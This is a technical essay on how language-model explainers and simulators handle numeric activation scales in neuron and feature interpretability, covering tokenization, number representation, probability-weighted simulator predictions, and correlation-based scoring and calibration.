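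Many of the addition errors came from shifting one number relative to the other. The shift was most often three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to group digits in threes, and one place for Gemini 2.5, which appears to use single digits. This is good evidence that tokenization shapes the errors, but it doesn't show which scheme is better. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites experiments in which single-digit tokens gave better arithmetic, but Bie and colleagues found that models with single-digit tokens made more shifting errors overall.

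Hardly any of this affects integers from 0 to 10. The explainer doesn't have to add them, and 0 to 9 are single tokens in both schemes. The exception is 10, which is one token for GPT-5 but a 1 followed by a 0 for a single-digit tokenizer. In the second case, the highest value on the scale starts with the same token as 1, one of the lowest. A model that reads both tokens can tell 10 from 1, but the split matters more when a simulator has to produce the number. Anthropic's scale of 0 to 9 avoids the split.

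Three-digit tokens also weaken one likely reason for having only eleven levels, which is that decimals take several tokens. *Temporal Tokenization Strategies for Event Sequence Modeling with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "0.076", which splits into "0", ".", "07" and "6", and none of these pieces means much alone. But integers from 0 to 100 would each take one token in GPT-5 or a newer Llama model, just as integers from 0 to 10 do, so the explainer could get about nine times as many levels without a longer prompt.

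### How models represent the size of a number

Even if an explainer reads "7" as one token, it still needs to represent 7 as much more than 2 and a little less than 8. Researchers disagree about whether models represent numbers on a linear or a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, 1 and 2 are as far apart as 9 and 10, while on a logarithmic scale they are as far apart as 5 and 10, because both pairs have the same ratio.

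*Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found a compressed scale that resembles a logarithmic one. Other researchers had found linear representations, or separate representations of each digit. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tried to settle the question with three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. He put 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 into short sentences and recorded the models' internal states at each number. He then tested whether the distance between two states followed the difference between the numbers,

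$$d = a + b\,\lvert n_1 - n_2 \rvert ,$$

or the difference between their logarithms,

$$d = a + b\,\lvert \log n_1 - \log n_2 \rvert .$$

The logarithmic formula fitted better than the linear one in every layer of the upper half of each model. In the layers of Llama 3 8B where the pattern was strongest, it explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14–32% for the linear formula. Cacioli argues that the earlier linear results are compatible with this, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

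On a logarithmic scale, 1 and 2 are 6.6 times as far apart as 9 and 10. An explainer that relied on this representation would treat 9 and 10 as almost the same and 1 and 2 as clearly different. That would suit activations quite well, since an activation floored to 2 can be twice as strong as one floored to 1. But the most important distinction in the prompt is between 0 and 1. Cacioli's smallest number was 1, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so his results don't show how models represent the step from inactive to active.

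They also don't establish that models use these representations to compare numbers. When Cacioli altered the internal states along the direction that tracked size, the models' comparisons shifted somewhat if the change was in an early layer, but hardly at all if it was in the later layers where the logarithmic pattern was strongest. When comparing quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama and Qwen did better when the ratio was larger, while Mistral's answers depended more on the absolute difference. The paper's figures for Mistral may be unreliable, because it gives the model's accuracy on plain digits as 50.0% in one experiment and 99.4% in another.

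Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap between what models represent and what they do. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's internal state, to recover the logarithm of a number. The recovered numbers had a median error of about 2.3% on synthetic text and about 19% on scientific papers.

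The probe's estimates were no better than guessing for deciding which of two numbers was larger when the two were within about 15% of each other. On the 0–10 scale, that would include 7 and 8, 8 and 9, and 9 and 10. Yet the models themselves compared numbers written in the same notation with 100% accuracy, so they must use something more precise than this rough estimate of size, perhaps the digits themselves.

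When one number was in ordinary digits and the other in scientific notation, as in 580 and 5.7 × 10², models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose the larger one only 50–70% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so 94% of the time. This is a practical reason to rescale activations to integers from 0 to 10 before showing them to a model, since these integers all appear in ordinary digits. A list of unrounded activations could mix the two notations, because Python, for example, normally prints 0.00005 as 5e-05.

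### Long lists and many decimals

An explainer has to find the larger numbers in a list and relate them to the words beside them. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight leading models on nine numeric tasks, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits. Almost all the models were perfect at sorting a list, finding its minimum or maximum, and choosing the interval that contains a number. The models also did well on addition and averages. Models without long reasoning did poorly on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, and reasoning models used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

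This is encouraging for explainers, because ranking activations is close to the tasks the models could already do. But an activation prompt contains many numbers, and several benchmarks show that accuracy falls as lists get longer. *SortBench* (2025) found little difference between models on lists of up to eight items. On longer lists, they sorted less well and more often changed the contents or returned output in an invalid format. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) also found lower accuracy in longer contexts and in arithmetic on numbers with more digits. The models it tested were very poor at counting the numbers in a string of mixed characters.

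Newer results are better but show a similar limit. *SepSeq* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 51.6% on ten tasks with long numeric sequences. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy to 49.0%, while a method for handling long sequences raised it to 69.9% without retraining. The paper concludes that the main problem is reading the sequence rather than reasoning about it.

*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) used a simpler task, counting repeated items. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of 2026, counted up to 317 items with only a few errors, then failed abruptly. Beyond their limits, models often guessed round numbers. The limit also depended heavily on what separated the items. One leading model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

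OpenAI's explainer prompt contains 320 activations, which is long enough for these limits to matter. But most of the values are zero, each appears next to its word, and a few reading errors would rarely change an explanation, whereas one missed item makes a count or a sorted list wrong. The limits matter more for explanations that make claims about frequency, such as "usually activates on 'record', but only weakly in legal texts". Supporting such a claim requires estimating how often a pattern holds across many excerpts and comparing the strengths of the activations.

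The effect of separators also suggests that the layout of a prompt could matter more than the number of levels. The tab between each token and its activation could be replaced with another separator, which might work better or worse. Lee and colleagues' comparison of whole formats is consistent with this. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, human raters gave OpenAI's list 3.49 out of 5 and gave running text followed by a list of the strongest tokens 4.31. With GPT-4, the two formats scored 4.37 and 4.40.

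### How forecasters put numbers into models

Researchers who use language models to predict time series, such as temperatures or electricity demand, have tried many more ways of encoding numbers than interpretability researchers have. Both groups have to turn a long sequence of continuous values into tokens.

LLMTime (2023) uses an ordinary language model without retraining it. It rescales a time series by a percentile, writes each value with a fixed number of decimals, removes the decimal point, and separates the values with commas. With two decimals, 0.64 and 1.27 become 64 and 127. For models whose tokenizers group digits unevenly, it puts spaces between the digits so that each gets its own token. This encoding keeps the values' relative sizes to the chosen precision and gives very large values more digits, but it loses finer detail and the original scale. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting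 and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that spacing out the digits makes the tokens more regular but uses more of the context, and that doing so doesn't establish an advantage over a strong numerical baseline.

Chronos (2024) uses bins instead of digits. It divides a series by its average absolute value, sorts the results into about 4,000 equally wide bins between −15 and 15, and gives each bin its own token. A model is then trained on a large collection of time series to predict these tokens. Each value takes only one token, but differences within a bin are lost and values beyond the outermost bins are capped. The tokens also have no built-in order, so the model has to learn from data that bin 500 is next to bin 501.

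Dividing by the average would work badly for sparse features. If a feature is active on only one token in a 64-token excerpt, the average is 1/64 of that activation, so the scaled value is 64 however strong the activation was. Chronos would cap it at 15. If several tokens were equally active, their values would also be capped unless there were at least five of them.

Later encodings mostly try to keep the scale or the order that these methods lose:

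- *Towards Interpretable Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) rescales the values to two-digit integers from 00 to 99, with one token per digit, and trains small Qwen models on them.
- *Continuity and Ordinality Matter* (2026) divides by the largest absolute value and adds new tokens for the values between −1 and 1. It constrains these tokens to respect numerical order, and puts the original minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation in the prompt.
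- *Time Series as Language* (2026) encodes the scale as hexadecimal digits and the normalized shape as separate tokens from a trained autoencoder. The scale survives, but the shape keeps only what the autoencoder has learned to rebuild.

The table shows the results of applying four of the methods to a weak activation of 0.3 from a feature with a maximum of 8, rounding to the nearest level.

| Encoding | Divides by | Tokens per value | 0.3 becomes | What it drops |
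|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 0–10 | Maximum | Usually 1 | 0 | The scale and most weak activations |
| Two digits, 00–99 | Range of values | 2 | 04 | The scale and differences within about 1% of the range |
| *Continuity and Ordinality Matter*, steps of 0.01 | Largest absolute value | 1 new token | 0.04 | Differences within 1% of the maximum |
| Chronos | Average absolute value | 1 new token | Depends on the average | The scale and peaks above 15 times the average |

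Kreitner and colleagues developed BitTokens, which represent any number as a single token built from the bits that computers use to store it. The token keeps the number's sign, size and about 15 significant digits. Small models trained with BitTokens learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. An earlier method, xVal, multiplies one learned number token by the value itself. This preserves order, but values must stay between −5 and 5, which limits range and precision.

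Interpretability researchers can't easily adopt the methods that add new tokens, because a new token means nothing to a model that hasn't been trained on it. The language models they use as explainers are usually already trained and often available only through a company's API. Ordinary integers avoid this problem because language models have already learned their order.

Forecasting and explaining also use the numbers differently. A forecaster has to continue the sequence, so small errors in the input can spoil the output. An explainer has to find what the active words have in common, and it uses the numbers only to decide which words to look at and how much weight to give them. It needs to rank values and spot patterns but rarely to calculate, so BitTokens' gains in multiplication would be of little use to it.

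*KairosVL* (2026) found that commercial models answered questions about time series less accurately from text than from images, partly because they copied out large amounts of data while reasoning. An explainer given a long list of activations would have the same problem if it restated hundreds of zeros.

The two-digit scale is the easiest of these ideas to adopt, and it would help most with activations near zero. In the earlier exponential example with 1,000 active tokens, rounding down to a 0–10 scale turned 53% of them into 0, whereas a hundred levels would reduce that to about 7%. Marking every active token in running text would distinguish all of them from inactive tokens without adding levels, but the explainer would still need the numbers to tell a weak response from a strong one.

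## How the simulator's integers become predictions

The simulator has to produce a number for every token of the test text, whereas the explainer only has to read numbers. OpenAI's code averages the simulator's possible integers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one.

### OpenAI's all-at-once simulator

The faster of OpenAI's two original simulators, which the code calls "all at once", uses a single prompt to predict all the activations for an excerpt. The prompt starts with instructions, including a note that most activations will be 0, and several worked examples. The explanation being tested comes next, followed by the test excerpt. The excerpt is written as the usual list of tokens and activations, with "unknown" in place of every activation.

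The worked examples show the model that a run of "unknown" can end at any point. In the example for "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'", the first ten tokens of a film review have "unknown" beside them. Integers start at the eleventh token, including a 6 for "disappearing" and a 10 for the end of "reappearing". In other excerpts, the switch comes after three, five or twenty tokens, or integers appear from the start. The model should therefore give some probability to an integer on every line of the test excerpt, although the prompt always continues with "unknown".

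The code can read those probabilities because a language model computes a distribution over the next token at every position in its prompt, not only at the end. The request asks for no new text. It asks for the prompt back, with the 15 likeliest tokens at each position and the logarithm of each one's probability. At each "unknown", the code keeps only the tokens that are integers from 0 to 10. If integer $i$ has probability $p_i$, the prediction is

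$$\hat{n} = \frac{\sum_i i\,p_i}{\sum_i p_i},$$

where both sums cover only the integers among those 15 tokens.

The division is necessary because "unknown" takes some of the probability, and probably most of it. Suppose "unknown" gets 90%, 0 gets 1%, 1 gets 7% and 2 gets 2%. Dividing each integer's probability by their total, 10%, gives 10%, 70% and 20%, the example distribution in OpenAI's code. The prediction is then 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.1.

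The slower simulator, "one at a time", uses a separate prompt for each token. The prompt contains the excerpt as ordinary text up to that token, then repeats the token, and the model predicts its activation by generating one token. The code averages over the 15 most likely candidates for the generated token in the same way. A 64-token excerpt takes 64 prompts, each including the worked examples, but the model reads natural text and doesn't have to split its probability between integers and "unknown".

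With either method, the simulator predicts each token's activation without access to later text. This matches GPT-2, which computes each activation from the token and the text before it. The simulator's input also leaves out its own earlier predictions, so an error on one token doesn't carry over to the next.

### Why the average is finer than the integers

The most likely integer in the example above is 1. A second token with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% would have the same most likely integer, but its average would be 0.9 instead of 1.1. The averages therefore rank the first token above the second, a difference that would be lost if the most likely integer were used as the prediction.

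Averaging the possible integers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one matters most near zero, because 0 is the most likely integer for most tokens. Suppose a tenth of the tokens in a text fit an explanation, and the feature activates at 10 on 40% of those and at 0 everywhere else. If a simulator's probabilities matched these rates but didn't distinguish the active fitting tokens from the inactive ones, 0 would be the most likely integer for every token. Taking the most likely integer would then make every prediction 0, and the correlation with the true activations would be undefined. Averaging predicts 4 for each fitting token and 0 for the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.61.

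The average is also the best single guess if the aim is a small squared error. For an activation $a$ and a prediction $\hat{n}$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-\hat{n})^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \left(\mathbb{E}[a]-\hat{n}\right)^2 .$$

The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the expected squared error is smallest when $\hat{n}$ equals the expected value. In *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to language models in general and point out that the best number to predict from a model's probabilities depends on how the prediction will be scored. For absolute error, for example, the best prediction is the median.

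All this assumes that the probabilities are sensible. The averaged values also differ in meaning from finer activations in the explainer's prompt, because much of their detail reflects the simulator's uncertainty. A prediction of 1.1 can come from probabilities concentrated on a weak activation, or from an 11% probability of a 10 and an 89% probability of a 0.

### When the average misleads

If a simulator gives 50% to 0 and 50% to 10, the average is 5. This could happen with an explanation like "records" and a word that might mean either a sports record or a vinyl one. The simulator gives 5 no probability, yet predicting 5 has an expected squared error of 25, compared with 50 for predicting either 0 or 10. The average is therefore useful for scoring, but it describes the feature's behavior poorly. Putting the predictions back into the subject model would insert a half-strength activation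 where the real one is either full or absent.

A different error occurs when an integer is not among the 15 most likely tokens. "Unknown" normally takes one of the 15 places, and word fragments or stray punctuation can take others. Suppose that, of the total probability on integers, 95% is on 0, 3% on 1 and 2% on 10, which gives an average of 0.23. If 10 is not among the 15 tokens, the average drops to 0.03. The error is small on the 0–10 scale, but it removes the 2% chance that the feature is strongly active. If none of the 15 tokens is an integer, the code returns 0 without a warning, so a failed reading looks like a confident prediction that the feature is off.

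The most serious distortion occurs when a tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0". The code reads only one position, so it counts the model's probability for 10 as probability for 1. If the model assigns 60% to 10, 30% to 9 and 10% to 8, the average should be 9.5, but the code would compute 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.1. Tokens with the strongest simulated activations would then get lower predictions than tokens with moderately strong ones. A scale of 0 to 9 prevents this. Multiplying the probability of "1" by the probability that "0" follows it also prevents it, but requires reading a second position.

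The list format itself causes some errors, because the line break before a token can merge with the token, for example when the token is also a line break. The model then never reads the original token, and the code records a 0 for it. So a feature that responds to line breaks could get a poor score even if its explanation is right.

### Asking for the numbers directly

The all-at-once method needs probabilities for the text in the prompt, which few providers return. According to a comment in a later version of OpenAI's code, the company's public interface no longer returned the probabilities needed for scoring. OpenAI also stopped returning prompt probabilities for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, one of its last models with the older text-completion interface, and kept them only for base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions.

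OpenAI's developers responded with a third simulator that needs no probabilities. Its prompt uses a structured data format called JSON and contains the explanation, the full text and a list of tokens with blank activations. The model copies out the list and fills in values from 0 to 10. The code sets the sampling temperature to 0, so the model writes the most likely token at each step. The prompt doesn't ask for integers, and the code accepts decimals. The code also puts the activations from the worked examples into the prompt without rescaling them, so they must already be on the 0–10 scale.

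| | All at once | One at a time | Written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for 64 tokens | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| Text available for each prediction | Up to the token | Up to the token | Whole excerpt |
| Earlier predictions | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
| Probabilities needed | At every position in the prompt | For one generated token | None |
| Possible predictions | Any value from 0 to 10 | Any value from 0 to 10 | Numbers the model chooses to write |

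Having the simulator write the numbers out gives up the averaging and changes what information it can use. When it predicts a token's activation, it can now use words that come after the token, which the subject model could not do when it computed the activation. It can also use the values it has already written, which may make its predictions more consistent, but an early mistake can affect every later value.

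The code also replaces invalid output with zeros. If the model skips or repeats a token so that the list has the wrong length, the code sets every prediction for the excerpt to 0. It does the same if the output is not valid JSON, which could happen if a long excerpt pushes the answer past the 2,000-token limit. If a single value is outside the range, only that value becomes 0, so a model that writes 11 for an especially strong token is recorded as predicting the lowest value on the scale.

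OpenAI later restored probabilities to its chat interface, but only for generated text. Its guide *Using logprobs* describes an option to return the log probability of each output token. In a forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shares a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano. The one-at-a-time simulator needs only 15. Researchers could also compromise by having the model write out its list and averaging over the alternatives at each number. The all-at-once simulator still needs probabilities for the tokens in its prompt, which in practice usually means running an open-weight model on the researcher's own hardware.

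### Gemini Flash and the random baseline

*Jumping Ahead*, one of the larger simulation studies, used Gemini Flash to explain and simulate 1,000 features from each of 154 sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B. The explainer received integers, but the paper describes the simulator's task only as predicting an activation value for each token and doesn't mention averaging over probabilities. Varied worked examples were important for consistent results in both explanation and simulation.

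The study compared three sparse autoencoder designs. Their average correlations differed slightly, while correlations varied much more among features of the same design. Five human raters, who gave 405 ratings in all, also found the designs about equally interpretable.

As a baseline, the team scored features from a sparse autoencoder with random weights. Their average correlation was markedly lower than that of trained features, but still clearly above zero. A likely reason is that the simulator, though not shown the activations, predicted them for the same excerpts the explainer had seen. An explanation that simply names the active words in those excerpts can then earn a positive score even if the feature has no wider meaning. A random direction can also respond to particular words by chance. Zero is therefore the wrong reference point for judging a correlation, and explanations can look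 better than they are in a study without a random baseline.

### Simulators trained for the task

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, wanted to explain all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found OpenAI's all-at-once method too slow because it needs a large model to simulate activations from a prompt alone, and its separators and "unknown" placeholders make the prompt long. For each neuron, they scored 25 descriptions of its positive activations and 25 of its negative ones, each on 25 excerpts. That comes to about 573 million simulated excerpts of up to 95 tokens, so a separate prompt for each token would have been infeasible.

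They instead fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only to simulate neurons. Its input is a neuron's description followed by plain text, such as "Submissions are due September 1st". At each token, it predicts the neuron's activation as an integer from 0 to 10, instead of predicting the next word as a language model normally would. It needs no worked examples, tabs or placeholders. Simulation for the whole project took 2,891 GPU hours and cost about $5,200.

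Training had two stages. The first simulator learned from 2,109 neurons with randomly chosen descriptions, many of them poor. It then ranked the descriptions of 2,000 more neurons, and the second simulator learned from the best-ranked ones. The second stage is meant to teach the simulator what activations look like when the description is accurate.

In this pipeline, only the simulator used the 0–10 scale. The explainer received running text with double braces around tokens whose activations were above a certain quantile, but no activation values. When Choi and colleagues gave the explainer OpenAI's list of tokens and activations instead, its descriptions scored lower with both the fine-tuned simulator and a prompted one.

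Fine-tuning also gives the simulator's probabilities a clearer basis than prompting, where they depend on how the model interprets a few examples. A model trained on thousands of neurons learns how often each integer occurs for a given kind of description and text, so the probability-weighted average of the integers should estimate the expected integer. It is unclear from the post whether the fine-tuned simulator's predictions are averages or single integers. If training used the standard loss for language models, it treated the eleven integers as unordered labels. When the right answer was 10, the penalty would then be the same whether the model gave most of the probability to 9 or to 0.

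To test the descriptions, a human expert wrote competing descriptions for 100 neurons and could revise them after seeing the simulator's score. Choi and colleagues scored both sets with the fine-tuned simulator and with Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama, they used OpenAI's prompting and averaging method.

| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons where automated scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
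| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Changing the simulator moved the scores by more than 0.2, while changing the author of the descriptions moved them by about 0.05. The same description of a neuron can score fairly well or fairly poorly depending on the simulator, so absolute scores from different simulators aren't comparable. The ranking of the two sets of descriptions is more robust, since the automated ones scored higher under both simulators.

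Some of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage may come from patterns between wording and activations that mean nothing to a person, rather than from a better understanding of descriptions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it can learn such patterns. The pipeline could reinforce them, because the first simulator selected the descriptions used to train the second, and the second selected those that went into the final database. The human-written descriptions were not part of this process until the expert began revising them. The smaller gap under the prompted simulator, 0.04 instead of 0.06, is consistent with a slight bias toward automated wording, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

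### Simulators since 2025

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a simulator on sparse autoencoder features, with Neuronpedia's labels as the descriptions. They used it to grade models that had learned to describe a feature directly from its vector, without example text. Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.433 on average. Descriptions from the best of these models scored 0.456, although it had learned from labels of the same kind.

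The new descriptions may be more accurate, since a model trained on thousands of labels can smooth out the errors in individual ones. But the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia's labels, so it might give higher scores to typical phrasing, which a model trained on those labels would produce. Scoring both sets with an unrelated simulator, as Choi and colleagues did, would help separate these possibilities. Transluce, the research lab behind both simulators, has released the weights of the newer one, so other groups can score their explanations with the same simulator and use its probabilities.

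A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), calls this dependence on the simulator the main limitation of simulation scoring. A high score could reflect a good description or the simulator's own skill at recognizing patterns. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found a similar dependence in a related task, where language models predict another model's outputs with and without explanations. The explanations slightly helped Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4, which agreed on about 85% of their predictions. The explanations had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Its predictions also matched the explained model's outputs less often, so a lack of ability may be part of the reason.

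None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the integer scale. Choi and colleagues changed the simulator's size, training and prompt together, so we can't tell from the increase from 0.38 to 0.61 how much depends on the way probabilities are turned into predictions. A cleaner test would use a single simulator and compare its probability-weighted averages with its most likely integers.

### What rating scales show

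Researchers have run that comparison on language models that act as judges, for example by rating a summary from 1 to 5. Like a simulator, a judge has to express a matter of degree with a few allowed numbers.

*G-Eval* (2023), a method for rating generated text with GPT-4, uses the same averaging as OpenAI's simulator. The paper reports that one rating often dominated, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, and that models tended to give whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, broke the ties. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so *G-Eval* estimated them by asking for 20 ratings and counting how often each one appeared.

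The same workaround, averaging repeated answers, would suit a simulator that doesn't give probabilities. If it answers 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%, a single answer typically differs from the average of 1.1 by about 0.54. Averaging 20 answers reduces the typical error to about 0.12 but takes 20 times as many simulations.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's rating distribution with its most likely rating. The mean did better in every setting they tried, whether the judge rated one text, compared two or ranked several. They also found that step-by-step reasoning before the rating can concentrate the probabilities on a single rating, and that this often made the judge worse. A simulator that reasons first may have the same problem. If its reasoning has already settled on a number,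 averaging adds little.

A longer scale doesn't reliably produce finer ratings. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked models for ratings from 1 to 100. The answers clustered on round values such as 90 and 95, and much of the scale went almost unused. They recommended a setup with a 1–10 scale. These results come from older models and from judgments of text quality, where high ratings are common, whereas most activations are 0. But if a simulator also preferred round numbers and mostly answered in multiples of ten on a 0–100 scale, it would mostly be using the same eleven levels that a 0–10 scale provides.

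There is less reason to use a hundred levels for the simulator than for the explainer. The explainer receives measured values, and a finer scale preserves more of the differences between them. The simulator's answers are guesses, and averaging already produces values between the integers. A longer scale would also interfere with the averaging, because an interface that returns only the 20 likeliest tokens can include every integer from 0 to 10 but at most 20 of the 101 integers from 0 to 100.

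## What correlation scores ignore, and how predictions are put back into real units

A simulator might predict 5 and 10 for two tokens where a feature's real activations are 2 and 8. These predictions are nearly perfect by the usual score, correlation, because it ignores the difference in units. Anyone who wants to use the predictions in the subject model, or compare them with another feature's, has to convert them to real units first.

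### Three scores for the same predictions

OpenAI's code has fields for three scores. Let $a_i$ be the true activation on token $i$, let $\hat{n}_i$ be the simulator's prediction on the 0–10 scale, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar n$ be their averages. The main score is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat n_i-\bar n)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat n_i-\bar n)^2}} .$$

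The other two depend on the size of the errors. R-squared, in its usual definition, compares the squared errors with those from always predicting the average activation. The absolute-deviation score compares the absolute errors with those from always predicting 0:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat n_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}, \qquad D = 1-\frac{\sum_i |a_i-\hat n_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|} .$$

Both are 1 for exact predictions, and neither has a lower limit.

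Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 5 and 10. The correlation is $52.5/\sqrt{43 \times 68.75}$, or 0.97. The squared errors add up to 13, and the squared deviations of the true activations from their average add up to 43, so R-squared is 1 − 13/43, or 0.70. If another feature has activations of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 on the same tokens and gets the same predictions, the squared errors add up to 107.68 and the squared deviations to only 0.43, so R-squared falls to −249.

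| Score | Activations 0, 0, 2, 8 | Activations 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| R-squared, predictions as given | 0.70 | −249 |
| Absolute-deviation score, predictions as given | 0.50 | −13 |
| R-squared after the best linear conversion | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The correlation is the same in both columns because changing units doesn't affect it. Multiplying every activation by a positive constant scales the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, while a negative constant only reverses the correlation's sign. Adding a constant shifts the average equally, so the deviations from it don't change. StatProofBook gives the general proof for rescaling and shifting both lists at once.

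R-squared can be split into what correlation measures and what it ignores. If $s_a$ and $s_n$ are the standard deviations of the activations and the predictions, then

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(\frac{s_n}{s_a}-r\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar n-\bar a}{s_a}\right)^2 .$$

The middle term penalizes predictions with the wrong spread, and the last term penalizes predictions with the wrong average. The score for the larger feature is 0.932 − 0.089 − 0.145 = 0.698, and the score for the smaller one is 0.932 − 136.4 − 114.0. The simulator distinguishes the tokens equally well in both cases, so the whole difference comes from units it had no access to.

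This is a good reason to grade explanations by correlation, since an explanation like "terms related to records" doesn't indicate whether a feature peaks at 0.8 or 43. Correlation also helps when the thing being explained is changing. In one experiment that Atkinson and Feucht describe, OpenAI's team held the simulator's predictions fixed and adjusted a direction in GPT-2's internal state to correlate better with them. The team then wrote a new explanation and repeated the process, without having to refit the units at every step. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons.

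Correlation can also ignore an explanation's information about how strong a feature is. If the predictions take only two values, such as 0 for "doesn't fit" and some positive number for "fits", the choice of positive number doesn't affect the score. *Changing values doesn't affect Pearson correlation (for two-level vectors)* works through the algebra and reports that varying one value from 0.1 to 0.9 left the correlation unchanged. So a simulator that writes 2 for every matching token, because the explanation describes the feature as weak, scores the same as one that writes 9. Relative strength affects the score only if the simulator uses at least three levels.

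### Scores when most activations are zero

If every prediction is the same, the predictions have no spread, so the correlation is zero divided by zero. This can happen when a vague explanation leads the simulator to write 0 for every token. A comment in OpenAI's code mentions this case, and the function that returns the preferred score may then return nothing. The other scores can still be computed. For the activations 0, 0, 2 and 8, predicting 0 everywhere gives an R-squared of −0.58 and an absolute-deviation score of 0.

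The average score depends on how researchers handle undefined scores. If 20 of 100 explanations have undefined scores and the other 80 average 0.30, leaving out the 20 gives an average of 0.30, while counting them as 0 gives 0.24. Leaving them out favors a method that often makes constant predictions, because those failures don't lower its average. Counting them as 0 seems fairer, since a constant prediction gives no information about where the feature is active.

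A score can also be undefined because of which excerpts are chosen. If the active tokens of the Neuronpedia feature about records were scattered independently, five random excerpts of 64 tokens would contain none of them 68% of the time, and even a perfect explanation would have no score. OpenAI's mix of strongly activating and random excerpts avoids this but changes what the score measures.

A simulator's correlation score depends on how often the feature is active in the test text. Suppose a feature is either fully on or off, and a simulator marks 80% of its active tokens and wrongly marks 1% of the inactive ones. On random text, where 0.119% of tokens are active, its correlation is 0.26. On a mixture of five strong excerpts with five active tokens each and five random excerpts with none, its correlation is 0.77, with the same error rates. The score is higher because the mixture has far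 fewer inactive tokens for each active one, so 76% of the tokens the simulator marks are really active, compared with 9% in random text.

The mixture therefore penalizes overly broad explanations too little. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" covers all the right tokens and many wrong ones, but most of the wrong ones are in ordinary text that the test hardly samples. The real error rate may be higher than 1%, since an overly broad explanation can match many common words.

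Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank and applies the Pearson formula to the ranks, as the teaching site SciMinds shows in code. Any predictions in the right order therefore score 1, including those in the four-token example. Because it ignores the size of the steps, Spearman might seem a better fit than Pearson for a scale whose steps may not be equal.

The trouble is that nearly all of a sparse feature's activations tie at 0. They share one average rank, while a simulator that averages over probabilities gives them slightly different predictions, such as 0.02 for one token and 0.03 for another. If a share $f$ of a large number of tokens is active and no two predictions are equal, even a perfect ordering of the active tokens, with all of them above the inactive ones, scores only about

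$$\sqrt{1-(1-f)^3} .$$

That is 0.94 for a feature that is on half the time and 0.06 for the feature about records. From the second value, a reader who didn't know about the ties would think the simulator was useless.

Exact zeros in the predictions remove this problem, but Spearman correlation then penalizes a trivial false alarm almost as severely as a serious one. Suppose 990 of 1,000 tokens are inactive and the simulator correctly predicts 0 for all but one of them. If it predicts 0.1 for that token, the token's rank rises from about 495 to 990. Predicting 9 instead would raise it by at most ten more places. Computing the correlation on active tokens alone avoids the ties, but then false alarms don't count at all.

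### Converting predictions with a fitted line or percentiles

Calibration converts the simulator's predictions to the feature's own units. OpenAI's code supports two methods, a fitted line and percentile matching.

Fitting a line requires tokens with both a prediction and a true activation. Ordinary least squares finds the multiplier and offset that minimize the squared error. In the four-token example, the multiplier is 0.764 and the offset is −0.364, so predictions of 0, 5 and 10 become −0.36, 3.45 and 7.27. For the feature with activations ten times smaller, the multiplier and offset are also ten times smaller. In both cases R-squared rises to 0.93, which equals $r^2$, because the fit removes the two penalty terms in the formula above.

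The least-squares line here gives inactive tokens a small negative activation, which a feature that ends in a ReLU can't have. Setting negative results to 0 fixes this and slightly reduces the error. Which line is best depends on the score. For absolute deviations, multiplying by 0.8 with no offset scores 0.80, compared with 0.71 for the least-squares line.

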